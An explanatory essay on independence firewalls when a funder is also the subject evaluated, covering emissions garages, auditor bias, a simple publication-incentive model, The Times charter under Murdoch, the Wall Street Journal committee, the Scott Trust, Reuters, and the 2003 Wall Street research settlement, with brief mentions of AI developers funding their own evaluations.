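# Independence firewalls when the funder is the subject being evaluated

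## What an independence firewall is and how to tell whether it held

An independence firewall is a rule, contract or structure meant to stop a funder from influencing an evaluator's judgment. Firewalls matter most when the funder is also the subject of the evaluation. Listed companies pay the accountants who audit their books, a newspaper's owner pays editors who may have to report on the owner's other businesses, and AI developers commission some of the outside tests of their own systems. Here, a "funder-subject" is an organisation that pays for an evaluation of itself, or makes one possible by supplying data or access. The evaluator is whoever delivers the judgment, such as an editor, a stock analyst, an ethics board, an auditor or an AI tester. An adverse finding is a conclusion that the funder-subject would prefer not to see published.

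A driver who pays a garage to inspect their car is in the same position as an organisation that funds its own evaluation. In the early 1990s, drivers in most of California needed an emission certificate every two years. They chose and paid a private garage to do the inspection, and they wanted a pass. The state had set up a firewall of sorts. Software in the testing machines controlled much of the procedure, and undercover officials brought in cars rigged to fail and cited any garage that passed one. The firewall held only partly. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) compared the garages' results with about 2,500 roadside tests a year that state officials ran on randomly chosen cars, with nothing at stake for the driver. The private inspectors' conduct cut the failure rate for comparable vehicles from about 40% to about 20%.

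Hubbard's explanation is that garages want repeat business, which customers can withhold. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. The exception was newer cars still under warranty, which failed at dealers' garages no less often than in the state's tests. This fits the explanation, because their owners would not have paid for the repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found the same pressure in 28 million emissions tests in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed, so drivers could influence the results without threatening anyone.

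### Five levers

A funder-subject can keep a hold on its evaluator in five ways, and most firewalls deal with only some of them.

- Choosing the evaluator. This lever works before the evaluation starts, since an evaluator with a name for strictness may simply never get the job.
- Renewing the money. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, according to research that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, review. Some auditors also "low-ball": they sell the first audit cheaply in the hope of richer fees later, and so begin the relationship with something to lose.
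- Granting access. An evaluator may need the subject's data, systems or staff interviews to do the work at all. This access dependence remains even when somebody else pays.
- Approving publication. The power may be a full veto, or only a redaction right, which lets the subject take non-public information out of a report before release (the AI evaluation organisation METR has published a report in redacted form).
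- Hiring or dismissing staff. Auditors often take jobs with the companies they audit, as Arthur Andersen's did with Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 brought Andersen down too. A contract between two organisations may say nothing about what an individual evaluator hopes to do next.

Taking one lever away from the funder can leave the others as strong as before. For example, an evaluator with a guaranteed budget has nothing to report if it has no access, and even with full access it has a reason to soften its findings if its contract lasts only a year. In AI, developers still hold most of the levers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, conclude that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and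 what becomes public.

### Open pressure and moral seduction

Firewalls fail in two ways. One is open pressure, where the funder-subject threatens, bribes, dismisses or cuts off the evaluator because of what the evaluator has found or might find. A rule can describe and forbid such acts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted one. *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) bars a company's officers and directors from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the company's auditor. The SEC's examples include offering future employment, threatening to cancel an engagement if the auditor objects to the accounts, trying to have an objecting partner removed, and blackmail. An attempt can break the rule even if the auditor does not give in.

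Even here the rule is limited. The SEC concedes that a company may have many legitimate reasons to replace people on an audit or cancel a contract, and that doing so is a violation only when the company does it to sway the audit. Enforcement therefore depends on proving motive, and a client who waits for the contract to run out and then picks a more agreeable firm leaves very little evidence of motive.

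The other route needs no pressure. In what Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call moral seduction, influences build up gradually and slant a professional's conclusions without the professional noticing. They think deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors and unconscious bias is far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and for flaws in evidence that does not. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, which is a problem for auditors because most of their work is approving the client's accounts.

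An auditor can end up committing fraud without ever making a single decision to be dishonest. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly past that limit, and the auditor says nothing because objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, the two are working together to hide what happened in earlier years.

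Experiments give this account some support. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five fictional cases in which the accounting rules were ambiguous. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those "hired" by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount. But the pressure on the auditors was also very weak. They had no fee to gain and no client to face, and they had reason to be on their guard because all had recently left Arthur Andersen and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

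Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on whether people know they are slanting. Paid volunteers, not professionals, acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Each gave a public valuation and then a private one that only the experimenters would see, with a $3 bonus if the private one was close to an expert panel's figure. The private valuations were still biased, which suggests that the agents believed their public ones, though $3 is a weak incentive to reconsider.

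Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists also tend to favour the side they think is paying them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 of them to score the same offenders on standard tests of the risk of reoffending, and misled them about who was paying. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. Not every expert showed this bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

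A contract can forbid open pressure but does little to prevent moral seduction, because a contract forbids acts and the funder-subject has done nothing except be the client. A clause requiring impartiality also does little, because a seduced evaluator would sign it in good faith. When the SEC held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo that would show knowing corruption. The industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by the consulting work that auditors sold to the same clients. Moore and colleagues answer that people with no corrupt intent do not write incriminating memos. They propose changing auditors' incentives instead. Auditors would sell only audits, serve a fixed term during which the client could not fire them, then hand over to a different firm, and take no jobs with the companies they had audited.

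Nelson challenged their case, arguing that reformers should trust the profession and gather more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that inaction was the greater risk. Nelson had a point about the data. Moore and colleagues themselves grant that the evidence that letting clients hire and fire auditors harms audit quality is only indirect, and studies disagree on whether consulting fees bias auditors. The experiments show that professionals are biased, but they can't measure how large the bias is in a real audit. The garage data do measure its size in one trade, but failure rates can't show how many inspectors were knowingly biased.

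### A model of the decision to publish

A small piece of arithmetic helps to sort the safeguards. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers, and it treats the evaluator as a cool calculator. Let V be the value of future business from the funder-subject, p the chance that publishing an adverse finding loses that business, q the chance that someone discovers the suppression of the finding, and L the loss to the evaluator if that happens. The evaluator publishes if

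pV < qL

Suppose V is $2 million, p is 0.3, q is 0.05 and L is $5 million. Publishing costs the evaluator an expected $600,000 and suppression only $250,000, so the evaluator suppresses the finding. If a fixed-term contract cuts p to 0.1, the expected cost of publishing drops to $200,000 and the evaluator publishes. Any p below 0.125 would be enough. With p left at 0.3, a reformer would have to raise q above 0.12, or L above $12 million, to get the same result.

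The idea has a long history in accounting. In *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise the economist Linda DeAngelo's 1981 argument that an auditor tempted to please one client must weigh that client's future fees against the possible loss of all its other clients if the truth comes out. Big firms have more clients to lose, so they should be more independent. Simunic and Stein note that the argument assumes auditing gets cheaper as the auditor learns the client's business, which nobody had demonstrated. Later research on whether large firms resist pressure better is inconclusive.

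Each kind of safeguard acts on a particular term.

| Safeguard | Term | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with no right of dismissal | p | The funder-subject cannot end the work over a finding |
| Independent assignment, by lot or by a third party | p | The finding no longer affects who gets the next job |
| Pooled funding, from a common fund that all the evaluated companies pay into | p | The company under evaluation no longer decides on the fee |
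| Ban on selling other services to the same client | V | Less money rides on the client's goodwill |
| Repeat tests, undercover checks, protection for whistleblowers | q | Suppression becomes easier to discover |
| Fines, liability to investors, loss of a licence | L | Discovery costs the evaluator more |
| Right to publish without approval | none | The evaluator gets the decision, but the incentives stay as they were |

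The last row is easy to overlook. A contract that promises freedom to publish is useful because it removes the funder's veto, but evaluators may not use that freedom if they expect publishing to lose them the next contract.

Researchers have estimated similar quantities in real settings. Hubbard estimated that a garage that failed one more car a month would, in the long run, lose $97.69 a month in inspection revenue, which is roughly pV for a garage. The nearest figure for q comes from research on company fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the fall of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Its former clients suddenly came under scrutiny from new auditors, reporters and short-sellers, so misconduct that had begun before the collapse came to light more often there than at other companies. From the difference, they estimate that only about a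 third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, which they regard as an upper bound. If q were one third, the evaluator in the example would publish. But shareholders' lawyers and short-sellers watch listed companies, while usually nobody is watching an evaluator who drops a paragraph from a private report, so a much lower q seems reasonable there.

The arithmetic leaves out at least two things that favour suppression. The first is that an evaluating firm spreads L over all its partners, while the loss of an account may fall on the one partner whose career depends on it, so publishing can be better for the firm even when suppression is better for the person who writes the report. The second is moral seduction, in which an evaluator does not see the finding as adverse and so never compares pV with qL. Raising the fine does not correct this, but lowering p or V may help, since it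 reduces the stake that biases the judgment.

### Telling whether a firewall held

Three kinds of evidence can show that a firewall held: an adverse finding was published, the funder tried to retaliate and failed, or someone measured the evaluator's results against a comparison group and found no bias in the funder's favour.

A published adverse finding is the easiest of the three to find, and the weakest. It shows that some bad news got out, but the evaluator may have softened it, or published a small fault and withheld a large one. Failed retaliation is stronger evidence about the firewall itself. If an owner tries to dismiss an editor over a story and the charter prevents it, the charter has withstood pressure. But this doesn't show whether there were stories the editor never thought of running.

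Only a comparison can detect moral seduction, because a comparison does not depend on anyone noticing or confessing the bias. It requires people with a different stake, or none, to judge the same or similar things. California's roadside tests provided this comparison for the garages, the random split between company and investor provided it for the 139 auditors, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provided it for environmental auditors. Such comparisons are rare because they cost money and often need the funder-subject's cooperation.

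Case histories are a poor guide to whether firewalls hold, because the failures they record are the ones that drew attention, through a resignation or a lawsuit. To find less visible failures, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, surveyed researchers from 208 published trials of health programmes, on topics such as diet and smoking. They asked whether the funder had tried to delay, alter or block the results. Half replied, and 18% of those who answered the questions reported at least one such attempt. The sample came from published papers, so it excluded any trial that a funder had completely suppressed. No researcher with industry funding reported interference, which may mean that the companies behaved well, that few such researchers were in the sample, or that the worst cases were never published.

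A firewall is also untested if the evaluator has never published an adverse finding or complained of pressure, because that record has several possible explanations. The subject may have nothing to hide, or may have picked a mild evaluator. The evaluator may also have kept quiet or come to see things the client's way. Arthur Andersen shows how much a reputation can depend on who happened to look. It became a byword for failed auditing, yet the studies that Dyck and colleagues cite found that before the collapse its clients had no more accounting restatements than comparable companies with other auditors.

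## Newspaper charters that limit an owner's power over editors

Some newspaper owners have accepted charters that limit what they can do to an editor whose paper reports on their other businesses or political allies. A charter has four parts: what the owner promises, who can veto the hiring or firing of an editor, who can enforce the promises, and who can end the arrangement. The Times of London had a charter from 1981 to 2022 in which the promises were very broad, but the other three parts had weaknesses.

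### What Rupert Murdoch promised

In October 1980 the Thomson Organisation announced it would close The Times and The Sunday Times unless it could sell them by March 1981. In *Witness Statement of Keith Rupert Murdoch*, Murdoch (2012) recalls that Thomson wanted a quick sale to avoid heavy redundancy payments. Murdoch, who already owned The Sun and the News of the World, was the preferred buyer. A sale to an existing newspaper owner needed the consent of the trade secretary, John Biffen, and normally an investigation by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. Biffen consented four days after Thomson applied. He did not require an investigation because he accepted that the papers were uneconomic and the matter urgent.

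The charter helped the sale go ahead without the scrutiny it would otherwise have had. Cabinet minutes read out at the *Morning Hearing on 25 April 2012* (2012) of the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the British press, record that ministers thought the people calling for an investigation mainly wanted more authority behind Murdoch's promises of editorial freedom. The ministers thought Biffen could satisfy them by writing those promises into his consent to the sale.

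Times Newspapers (1981) announced the terms at a press conference. Murdoch could appoint or remove an editor only with the agreement of a majority of the "independent national directors", outsiders on the board of the papers' holding company. Neither he nor his managers could instruct the editors on the selection or balance of news and opinion, and the editors could publish news that conflicted with his commercial interests or political concerns. Only the editors, or people they had chosen, could instruct journalists. The editors would pick their own staff within an annual budget set by the board. The independent directors would arbitrate disputes. These terms went into the company's articles of association, and Biffen made that a condition of the sale.

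The charter removed one of the owner's five powers, approval of publication, and restricted another, dismissal. Murdoch nominated the editor, subject to the directors' approval, and kept control of the money.

### How Harold Evans left

Harold Evans had edited The Sunday Times for 14 years and sat on the committee that negotiated the promises. He became editor of The Times in 1981 and lasted a year.

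Evans told the Leveson Inquiry that Murdoch was an encouraging owner for the first six months, but that the pressure began in the autumn, when Margaret Thatcher's government was unpopular and The Times was critical of its economic policy. The managing director, Gerald Long, sent Evans a two-page letter complaining that the paper had printed official figures on the recession after the Chancellor had declared it over. Murdoch summoned editorial writers and columnists without telling Evans. When one columnist said he would rather not talk while the editor was absent, Murdoch replied, according to what the columnist told Evans, that the editor's absence was the reason for the talk. The charter gave Evans freedom within an annual budget, but he never got one, so he had to argue over every expense and at one point needed written permission to send a reporter to a fire.

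Murdoch told the same inquiry that he never gave Evans an instruction, and that the nearest he came was asking him to be consistent and not change sides from day to day. He said Evans had to go because the staff were in revolt. A history of The Times, quoted with some scorn by Ascherson in *Cross Words*, gives this some support. It records that the deputy editor and the managing editor both offered their resignations early in 1982, and that the chairman refused them and asked for Evans's instead. But Murdoch attributed the word "insurrection" to the home editor, Fred Emery, and Emery denied using it. Emery also insisted that Murdoch had told him the undertakings were "not worth the paper they're written on", which Murdoch denied saying or thinking.

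Both men had reasons to remember events as they did, and both accounts can be true. An owner may dislike an editor's politics while the editor is losing the support of his deputies.

The independent directors' actions are clearer. Management tried to move ownership of the two titles to another Murdoch company, at a meeting that Evans says only two of nine directors attended, and the independent directors forced a reversal. Besides Evans, an opposition MP described the reversal in the House of Commons that month. Evans also says that Murdoch asked the directors to approve Evans's removal, and that they refused and told Murdoch he would have to ask Evans himself. Four of them backed Evans. A fifth, Edward Pickering, was a Murdoch appointee and made clear that he would not help, and the sixth seat was empty.

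Murdoch asked Evans to resign. For four days Murdoch said that Evans had resigned and Evans denied it, according to Time's *Evans is out in London*. Evans then resigned, in a deal that reportedly included about $450,000 and a promise of silence. He told the inquiry that he had the votes to stay but could not face any more of it.

Two weeks later Biffen told Parliament that nobody had broken any of the conditions. When an MP called Evans's departure a constructive dismissal, Biffen answered that Evans had been under no obligation to resign and could have taken his case to the directors (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 March 1982 vol 21 cc3-4*, 1982).

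Biffen's answer on the resignation was correct under the text, but it exposed a weakness in the text. A veto on dismissal protects an editor who would rather stay and fight than leave with money, but it doesn't stop an owner from making staying miserable and leaving lucrative. Once the editor has resigned, the directors have no dismissal to block and no dispute to settle. Biffen's answer is harder to accept on the other promises. If Evans's account of the budget and of the private talks with his staff is correct, Murdoch had broken those promises months earlier, and no official checked.

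### The directors' stand in 2013

Murdoch later gave the best evidence that the charter did restrain him. He told a House of Lords committee in 2007 that the law prevented him from instructing the editors of The Times and The Sunday Times, whereas at The Sun he decided major questions such as which party to back. The contrast is informative because he owned all three papers, though a tabloid and a paper of record differ in other ways. He also told the committee that his first nominee as editor of The Times had split the directors, but that they had not rejected him.

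The directors once resisted the company for a time. In December 2012 the editor of The Times, James Harding, resigned, saying it was clear to him that the company wanted someone new, as Ponsford reported. Evans called it déjà vu. Because Harding had resigned, the directors again had no dismissal to veto. But when the company nominated John Witherow to succeed him and Martin Ivens to take Witherow's place at The Sunday Times, the directors declined to approve either man. They worried that the company meant to merge the two papers, which the charter forbade. At the time, the company was openly asking for a review of the charter to cut costs.

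Both men worked as "acting" editors for about eight months. The directors confirmed them after a second round of interviews and new written assurances that the company would keep the papers separate. InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed* also reports that the directors would commission independent audits of any plan that threatened the papers' distinct characters, and that staff could contact the directors through a whistleblowing service.

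The veto evidently had some force, since the company needed the directors' signature and had to make a concession to get it. But that concession concerned the separation of the papers. The directors obtained nothing new on an editor's freedom to offend the owner, and the company's chosen editors were doing the job throughout.

News UK, the British arm of Murdoch's company, later reported that no dispute between editors and the proprietor had reached the directors in the ten years to 2021, a period in which Harding left. The number of formal disputes is therefore a very poor measure of pressure, because the editors most likely to have a dispute can leave instead.

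### A stronger charter, then none

In 2019, when the charter had been in force for 38 years, News UK asked the government to let the two papers share journalists. The culture department, DCMS, used the request to examine the whole arrangement. Its *Notice of consultation on the proposed undertakings given by News Corp UK* (2019) reports that the independent directors had not been required to be independent of News UK, had no term limits, and had no duty to meet the editors or check that the company was keeping its promises. It also reports that editors had no clear way to bring the directors a complaint, and that the directors had no procedure for reporting a breach to the minister.

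News UK's *Undertakings instead of conditions attached to the Secretary of State's consent* fixed most of this. New directors could not belong to the Murdoch family, have worked for the Murdoch companies in the previous five years, or have done significant business with them in the previous three. Directors could serve at most nine years. They had to meet each editor at least twice a year and report annually to the minister, and the company had to pay for their independent legal advice. Their rulings in disputes were binding. The campaign group Hacked Off still warned that the company could redraw or ignore some of the new safeguards over time.

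Only the minister could release News UK from the undertakings, and 18 months later the company asked to be released from all of them. Its reasons were that print sales were falling, the pandemic had made things worse, and no competitor had to bear the cost of running two separate papers. Both editors wrote in support and said they knew of no attempt by the proprietor to restrict what they published. The independent directors, including Grabiner and Hill, also supported the release. In their letter, they called the undertakings "no longer relevant" to the changed industry and suggested putting assurances of independence in the editors' contracts instead.

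The editors' support for release is weak evidence, since News UK's chief executive appoints and manages them. The directors' support deserves more weight, because they had less to gain by pleasing the company. Even so, almost every argument for release was about the cost of keeping the two papers separate. Letting an editor criticise the owner costs very little, and the government could have kept that obligation while allowing the papers to merge their operations.

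Ofcom, the UK media regulator, pointed out this option to the minister in *Application by News Corp UK and Ireland Limited to release the Undertakings* (2021). It concluded that the independent directors had been "some constraint" on the Murdoch family and that removing them would increase the potential for influence, though it could not know how the papers would have behaved without them. It also judged that the protections proposed in their place guaranteed nothing, because News UK could later rewrite the editors' contracts or dissolve the independent committee it proposed to set up. Only the editor could sue over a breach of the contract, and the public might never hear of it. The committee would normally have no say in choosing or dismissing editors.

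Ofcom nevertheless advised that full release was unlikely to harm the public interest. Its main reason was that The Times and The Sunday Times accounted for only 0.69% of national news consumption across all media, so even a biased Times could have little effect on public opinion. That reasonably addresses whether one owner has too much political power, but it has no bearing on whether The Times can report honestly on Murdoch.

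The minister, Nadine Dorries, made the final decision to release News UK from its undertakings on 10 February 2022 (UK Parliament, *Media Update*, 2022). She did not adopt Ofcom's suggestion to keep some safeguards binding. Within weeks, 17 directors of the holding company resigned, including the independent ones (Tobitt, *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end*, 2022). In place of the undertakings, News UK offered the clauses in the editors' contracts and a committee of at least three people to rule on disputes.

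### The Wall Street Journal's committee

When Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007, the selling family, the Bancrofts, tried a private version of the same idea. They had first asked for much more, according to *Conflicts at Dow Jones* in the Columbia Journalism Review. They wanted Dow Jones to have its own board, whose directors from outside News Corporation would have the sole right to hire and fire the top editors, and they wanted four named people to keep their jobs.

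A five-member special committee protected three editors: the Journal's managing editor, the editor of its opinion pages and the managing editor of Dow Jones's newswire. According to Article & Journal Resources' *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007), the company needed the committee's approval to hire or remove any of the three, the editors could appeal to it, and it could go to court to enforce its decisions. News Corporation again set the budgets. Enforcement was better than in London in one respect, because the committee was a party to the contract and did not need a minister to act.

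In April 2008 the Journal's managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure, reportedly with a large payment. The committee learned of it afterwards and complained that the company's conduct had "failed to meet the letter and the spirit" of the agreement, according to NBC News' *Wall St. Journal editor's resignation questioned*. It then concluded that editorial integrity had played no part in the matter, called the process unacceptable and accepted an apology from the Journal's publisher, Les Hinton, according to WARC, a marketing news service. The committee also approved Brauchli's successor, Robert Thomson, a former Times editor, shortly after saying it was "concerned" about his role in the departure.

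The agreement relied on the editor to complain. CJR's *The WSJ's Committee That Failed* argued that this did not excuse the committee, because the agreement also covered changes to an editor's duties and authority, and the committee owed its duty to the paper and its readers, whatever Brauchli had accepted. That seems right. A simple fix would be to require the committee's consent to any departure, including a resignation, and to have it interview the editor before anyone signs a severance agreement. This could not force an editor to stay, but it would make it much harder to buy the editor's silence.

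A promise made in the 2025 sale of an American broadcaster returned enforcement to the government. Skydance, a film company, needed the consent of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to take over Paramount, which owned the broadcaster CBS. That July, it promised the FCC that CBS's news would be fair and reflect varied viewpoints, and that an ombudsman would review complaints of bias for at least two years. The ombudsman reports to the merged company's president, so only the FCC can enforce the promise from outside. The FCC commissioner Anna Gomez objected that this gave the government control over editorial judgment. The promise also gave no one a veto over appointments, and that October the company made Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News, reporting directly to its chief executive, David Ellison.

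### Trusts and blocking shares

All these charters try to restrain an owner who stays in place, whereas the Scott Trust removed the owner. In 1936 John Russell Scott, whose family owned the Manchester Guardian, gave his shares to trustees, partly to save the paper from inheritance taxes that could have forced a sale. The trust, which later became a company, owns The Guardian and appoints its editor, and no proprietor with other businesses controls it. This goes further than a trust that only pays the evaluator, as Meta's does for its Oversight Board. The editor still has an employer, but that employer exists to keep the paper independent and cannot take profits out of it.

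The protection covers only what the Scott Trust was set up to protect, and its trustees' central duty was to secure The Guardian's future. The Guardian's parent company had also owned The Observer, a Sunday paper, since 1993. In December 2024 it agreed to sell The Observer to Tortoise Media, a much smaller news company. Journalists at both titles had gone on strike against the plan, but The Observer's staff had no veto. The sale went through in April 2025, and the Scott Trust took a minority stake in the buyer.

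When the news agency Reuters went onto the stock market in 1984, it issued a single Founders Share to a company run by trustees, who were to defend the agency's principles of independence and freedom from bias. The share could outvote all others combined if anyone tried to take control or rewrite the protected rules, and no shareholder was to hold 15% or more. Unlike the Times directors, the trustees could act without waiting for an editor to complain or a minister to intervene.

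In 2008, the first time a buyer came along with a good offer, the Reuters trustees waived the limit meant to stop any one shareholder from gaining control. The buyer was the Canadian company Thomson, and the Thomson family, which had sold The Times to Murdoch in 1981, would hold about 53% of the merged business. The trustees decided that Reuters would be safer inside a stronger company and accepted the family's commitment to uphold the principles. They may well have been right. They also kept a means of enforcement that the Times directors lost in 2022, because the Founders Share survived the merger.

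### What happens to the coverage

What happens to editors is only indirect evidence of what papers print. A few studies have measured coverage itself. It helps to distinguish an owner changing a paper's general politics from the paper going easy on its owner. Only the second is a case of an evaluator failing to judge its funder. Most of what Evans complained about, including the quarrels over the recession, was of the first kind.

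The best-known finding about the Journal comes from *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, a 2018 study by Allison Archer and Joshua Clinton. They collected every front-page story and editorial over 27 months around the 2007 sale and compared the change at the Journal with the change at The New York Times. Relative to the Times, the Journal's front page carried markedly more politics after the sale, while the amount of political content on its opinion pages did not change. Comparisons with USA Today and The Washington Post gave similar results. The special committee was in place when the front page changed. However, the study measured how much politics the Journal covered, so it does not show that the paper went easier on News Corporation. The increase may simply reflect Murdoch's view of how to sell papers.

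Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman came closer to that question in *Corporate Ownership and News Bias* (2000), which compared newspapers' coverage of the US Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act loosened the limits on how many television stations one company could own. Newspapers whose owners stood to gain from this gave less attention to its possible harms than newspapers whose owners did not. The study can't rule out that companies with television stations run different sorts of newspapers anyway, but it is still the nearest thing here to a direct measurement of papers softening their coverage for an owner, and this happened without anyone needing to dismiss an editor.

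Advertisers are funders too, and their payments are easier to track. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, 2006) examined which mutual funds financial publications recommended. In three personal finance magazines (Money, Kiplinger's and SmartMoney), a fund company's past advertising predicted favourable mentions of its funds, even after controlling for the funds' characteristics. It did not predict them in The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. The magazines depended much more on fund advertising, so they had more to lose by annoying a fund company (a larger V in the earlier arithmetic). Readers seem to have lost little, because the funds that the magazines would probably have recommended without the bias earned similar returns.

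Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues compared US newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls with the manufacturers' advertising in the same newspapers in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021). Readers want to know about recalls and manufacturers would rather they didn't, which makes it easier to distinguish advertisers' influence from readers' preferences. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition with other newspapers for readers reduced this bias, while competition with online platforms for advertising increased it. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that less coverage led to more road deaths.

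None of the four studies compares newspapers with a charter to newspapers without one, so the effect of a charter on coverage remains unmeasured. The advertising results do show a gap in the Times model. Its editors could refuse any advertisement, but nothing in the charter replaced the lost income if an advertiser left over a story.

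## Walls between research and banking inside investment banks

Investment banks publish opinions on companies that are also their customers. A bank's "sell-side" analysts study listed companies and advise investors to buy, hold or sell the shares. Another part of the bank earns fees from those companies by selling their new shares and bonds to investors (underwriting) and by advising them on mergers. A company doesn't pay for the research, as it would for a credit rating, but it decides which bank gets its next deal, so the bank has a reason to want its analysts to be positive about the company.

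In the 1990s, analysts' pay gave them a reason to help their banks win underwriting business. According to Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, an analyst's pay depended mainly on reputation and revenue. Research directors judged reputation partly by an annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. The easiest revenue to measure came from underwriting, and analysts who helped to win deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not. In surveys, about 75% of executives who had taken a company public called the research department and its analyst key factors in choosing the lead bank. A Morgan Stanley memo that The Wall Street Journal reported in 1992 gave the bank's policy as "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

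### The bias before the reforms

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Over the following year, the lead underwriters' own analysts issued 112 new "buy" recommendations on these companies, and analysts at other firms issued 102. The underwriters' analysts had helped prepare the share sales and should have known the companies better, so one might have expected their picks to perform better.

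A year after the recommendation, the underwriters' picks were on average 5.3% behind shares of companies of similar size, while the other analysts' picks were 13.1% ahead. Underwriters' analysts also seem to have stepped in when a share price needed support. In the 30 trading days before they said "buy", the share had typically been falling against the market, whereas the shares that other analysts recommended had been rising. Analysts issued only three "sell" recommendations on these companies in the sample, and none came from the lead underwriter.

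A lack of skill can't explain this, because at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the bank's picks among other banks' clients did better than its picks among its own. Innocent explanations remain. A company may hire the bank that honestly thinks most highly of it, and an analyst who has spent months preparing a sale may become attached to the company. Both would be cases of moral seduction. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals which explanation they believed. Of the 26 who replied, 23 thought the analysts were protecting business relationships, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. This is only a poll of opinions, but the bankers who gave this answer had nothing to gain by giving it.

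Whether the praise won any business is less clear. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm's *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates* examined 16,625 American share and bond offerings between December 1993 and June 2002 and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations helped a bank win the work. Analysts could still have faced pressure to praise companies. If almost every bank praises a company, praise gives none of them an advantage, but a critical report might cost a bank the deal.

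Researchers also disagree about how much harm investors suffered. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that the market discounted the optimism of conflicted analysts. In Michaely and Womack's sample, the market discounted it only partly. Prices rose 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% around an outsider's, and the underwriters' picks then performed worse. Professional investors may have known to discount a bank's research while the public did not. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a study by De Franco, Lu and Vasvari that is consistent with this. The study found that money moved from individual investors to institutions in the period when the banks allegedly published biased research.

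### The terms of the 2003 settlement

In 2001, after the crash in internet shares, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating Merrill Lynch and its internet analyst Henry Blodget. The SEC, the securities industry's own regulators and other states later joined. They alleged that bankers had helped decide what analysts were paid and which companies they covered, and had implicitly promised clients favourable research. On 28 April 2003 ten firms settled without admitting or denying the charges. Deutsche Bank's securities arm and Thomas Weisel Partners followed in 2004 on much the same terms. The settlements became known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement.

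The first ten firms agreed to pay $1,387.5 million, of which $875 million was penalties and surrendered profits, $432.5 million was for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most at $400 million, according to the Alabama Securities Commission (2003). Merrill Lynch and Credit Suisse First Boston paid $200 million each, and Piper Jaffray paid the least, $32.5 million. Regulators also permanently barred two star analysts, Blodget, who paid $4 million, and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, who paid $15 million. Cydney Posner, of the law firm Cooley, wondered whether the two men's payments equalled even one year's bonus.

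The settlement also required each bank to build a wall between research and banking.

| Subject | What the bank had to do | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines and budget | Keep the two departments physically apart, with senior managers setting the research budget without bankers' input | Independent monitors and industry examiners |
| Pay | Cut analysts' pay loose from banking revenue and keep bankers out of their appraisals | A committee inside the bank, using written records |
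| Conversations | Let bankers and analysts discuss the merits of a deal only with a chaperone present | The bank's legal and compliance staff |
| Selling | Keep analysts out of pitches for banking business and out of "roadshows" that market a deal to investors | Industry examiners |
| Independent research | Contract with at least three outside research firms for five years and give their work to customers | A monitor at each bank, reporting to regulators |

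The banks' own employees did most of the daily checking. But the terms were part of federal court judgments, so the banks could not change them without a judge's approval.

The wall kept bankers out of decisions about the analyst's pay, appraisal and choice of companies to cover, but a company could still take its next deal to another bank. In the earlier arithmetic, V fell for the analyst, who no longer shared in the fees, but stayed the same for the bank. An executive who wanted the fees therefore still had a motive to look for a way around the wall. The requirement to buy outside research addressed this by giving customers a second opinion from a firm with no deals to lose. That requirement ended for most of the banks in July 2009.

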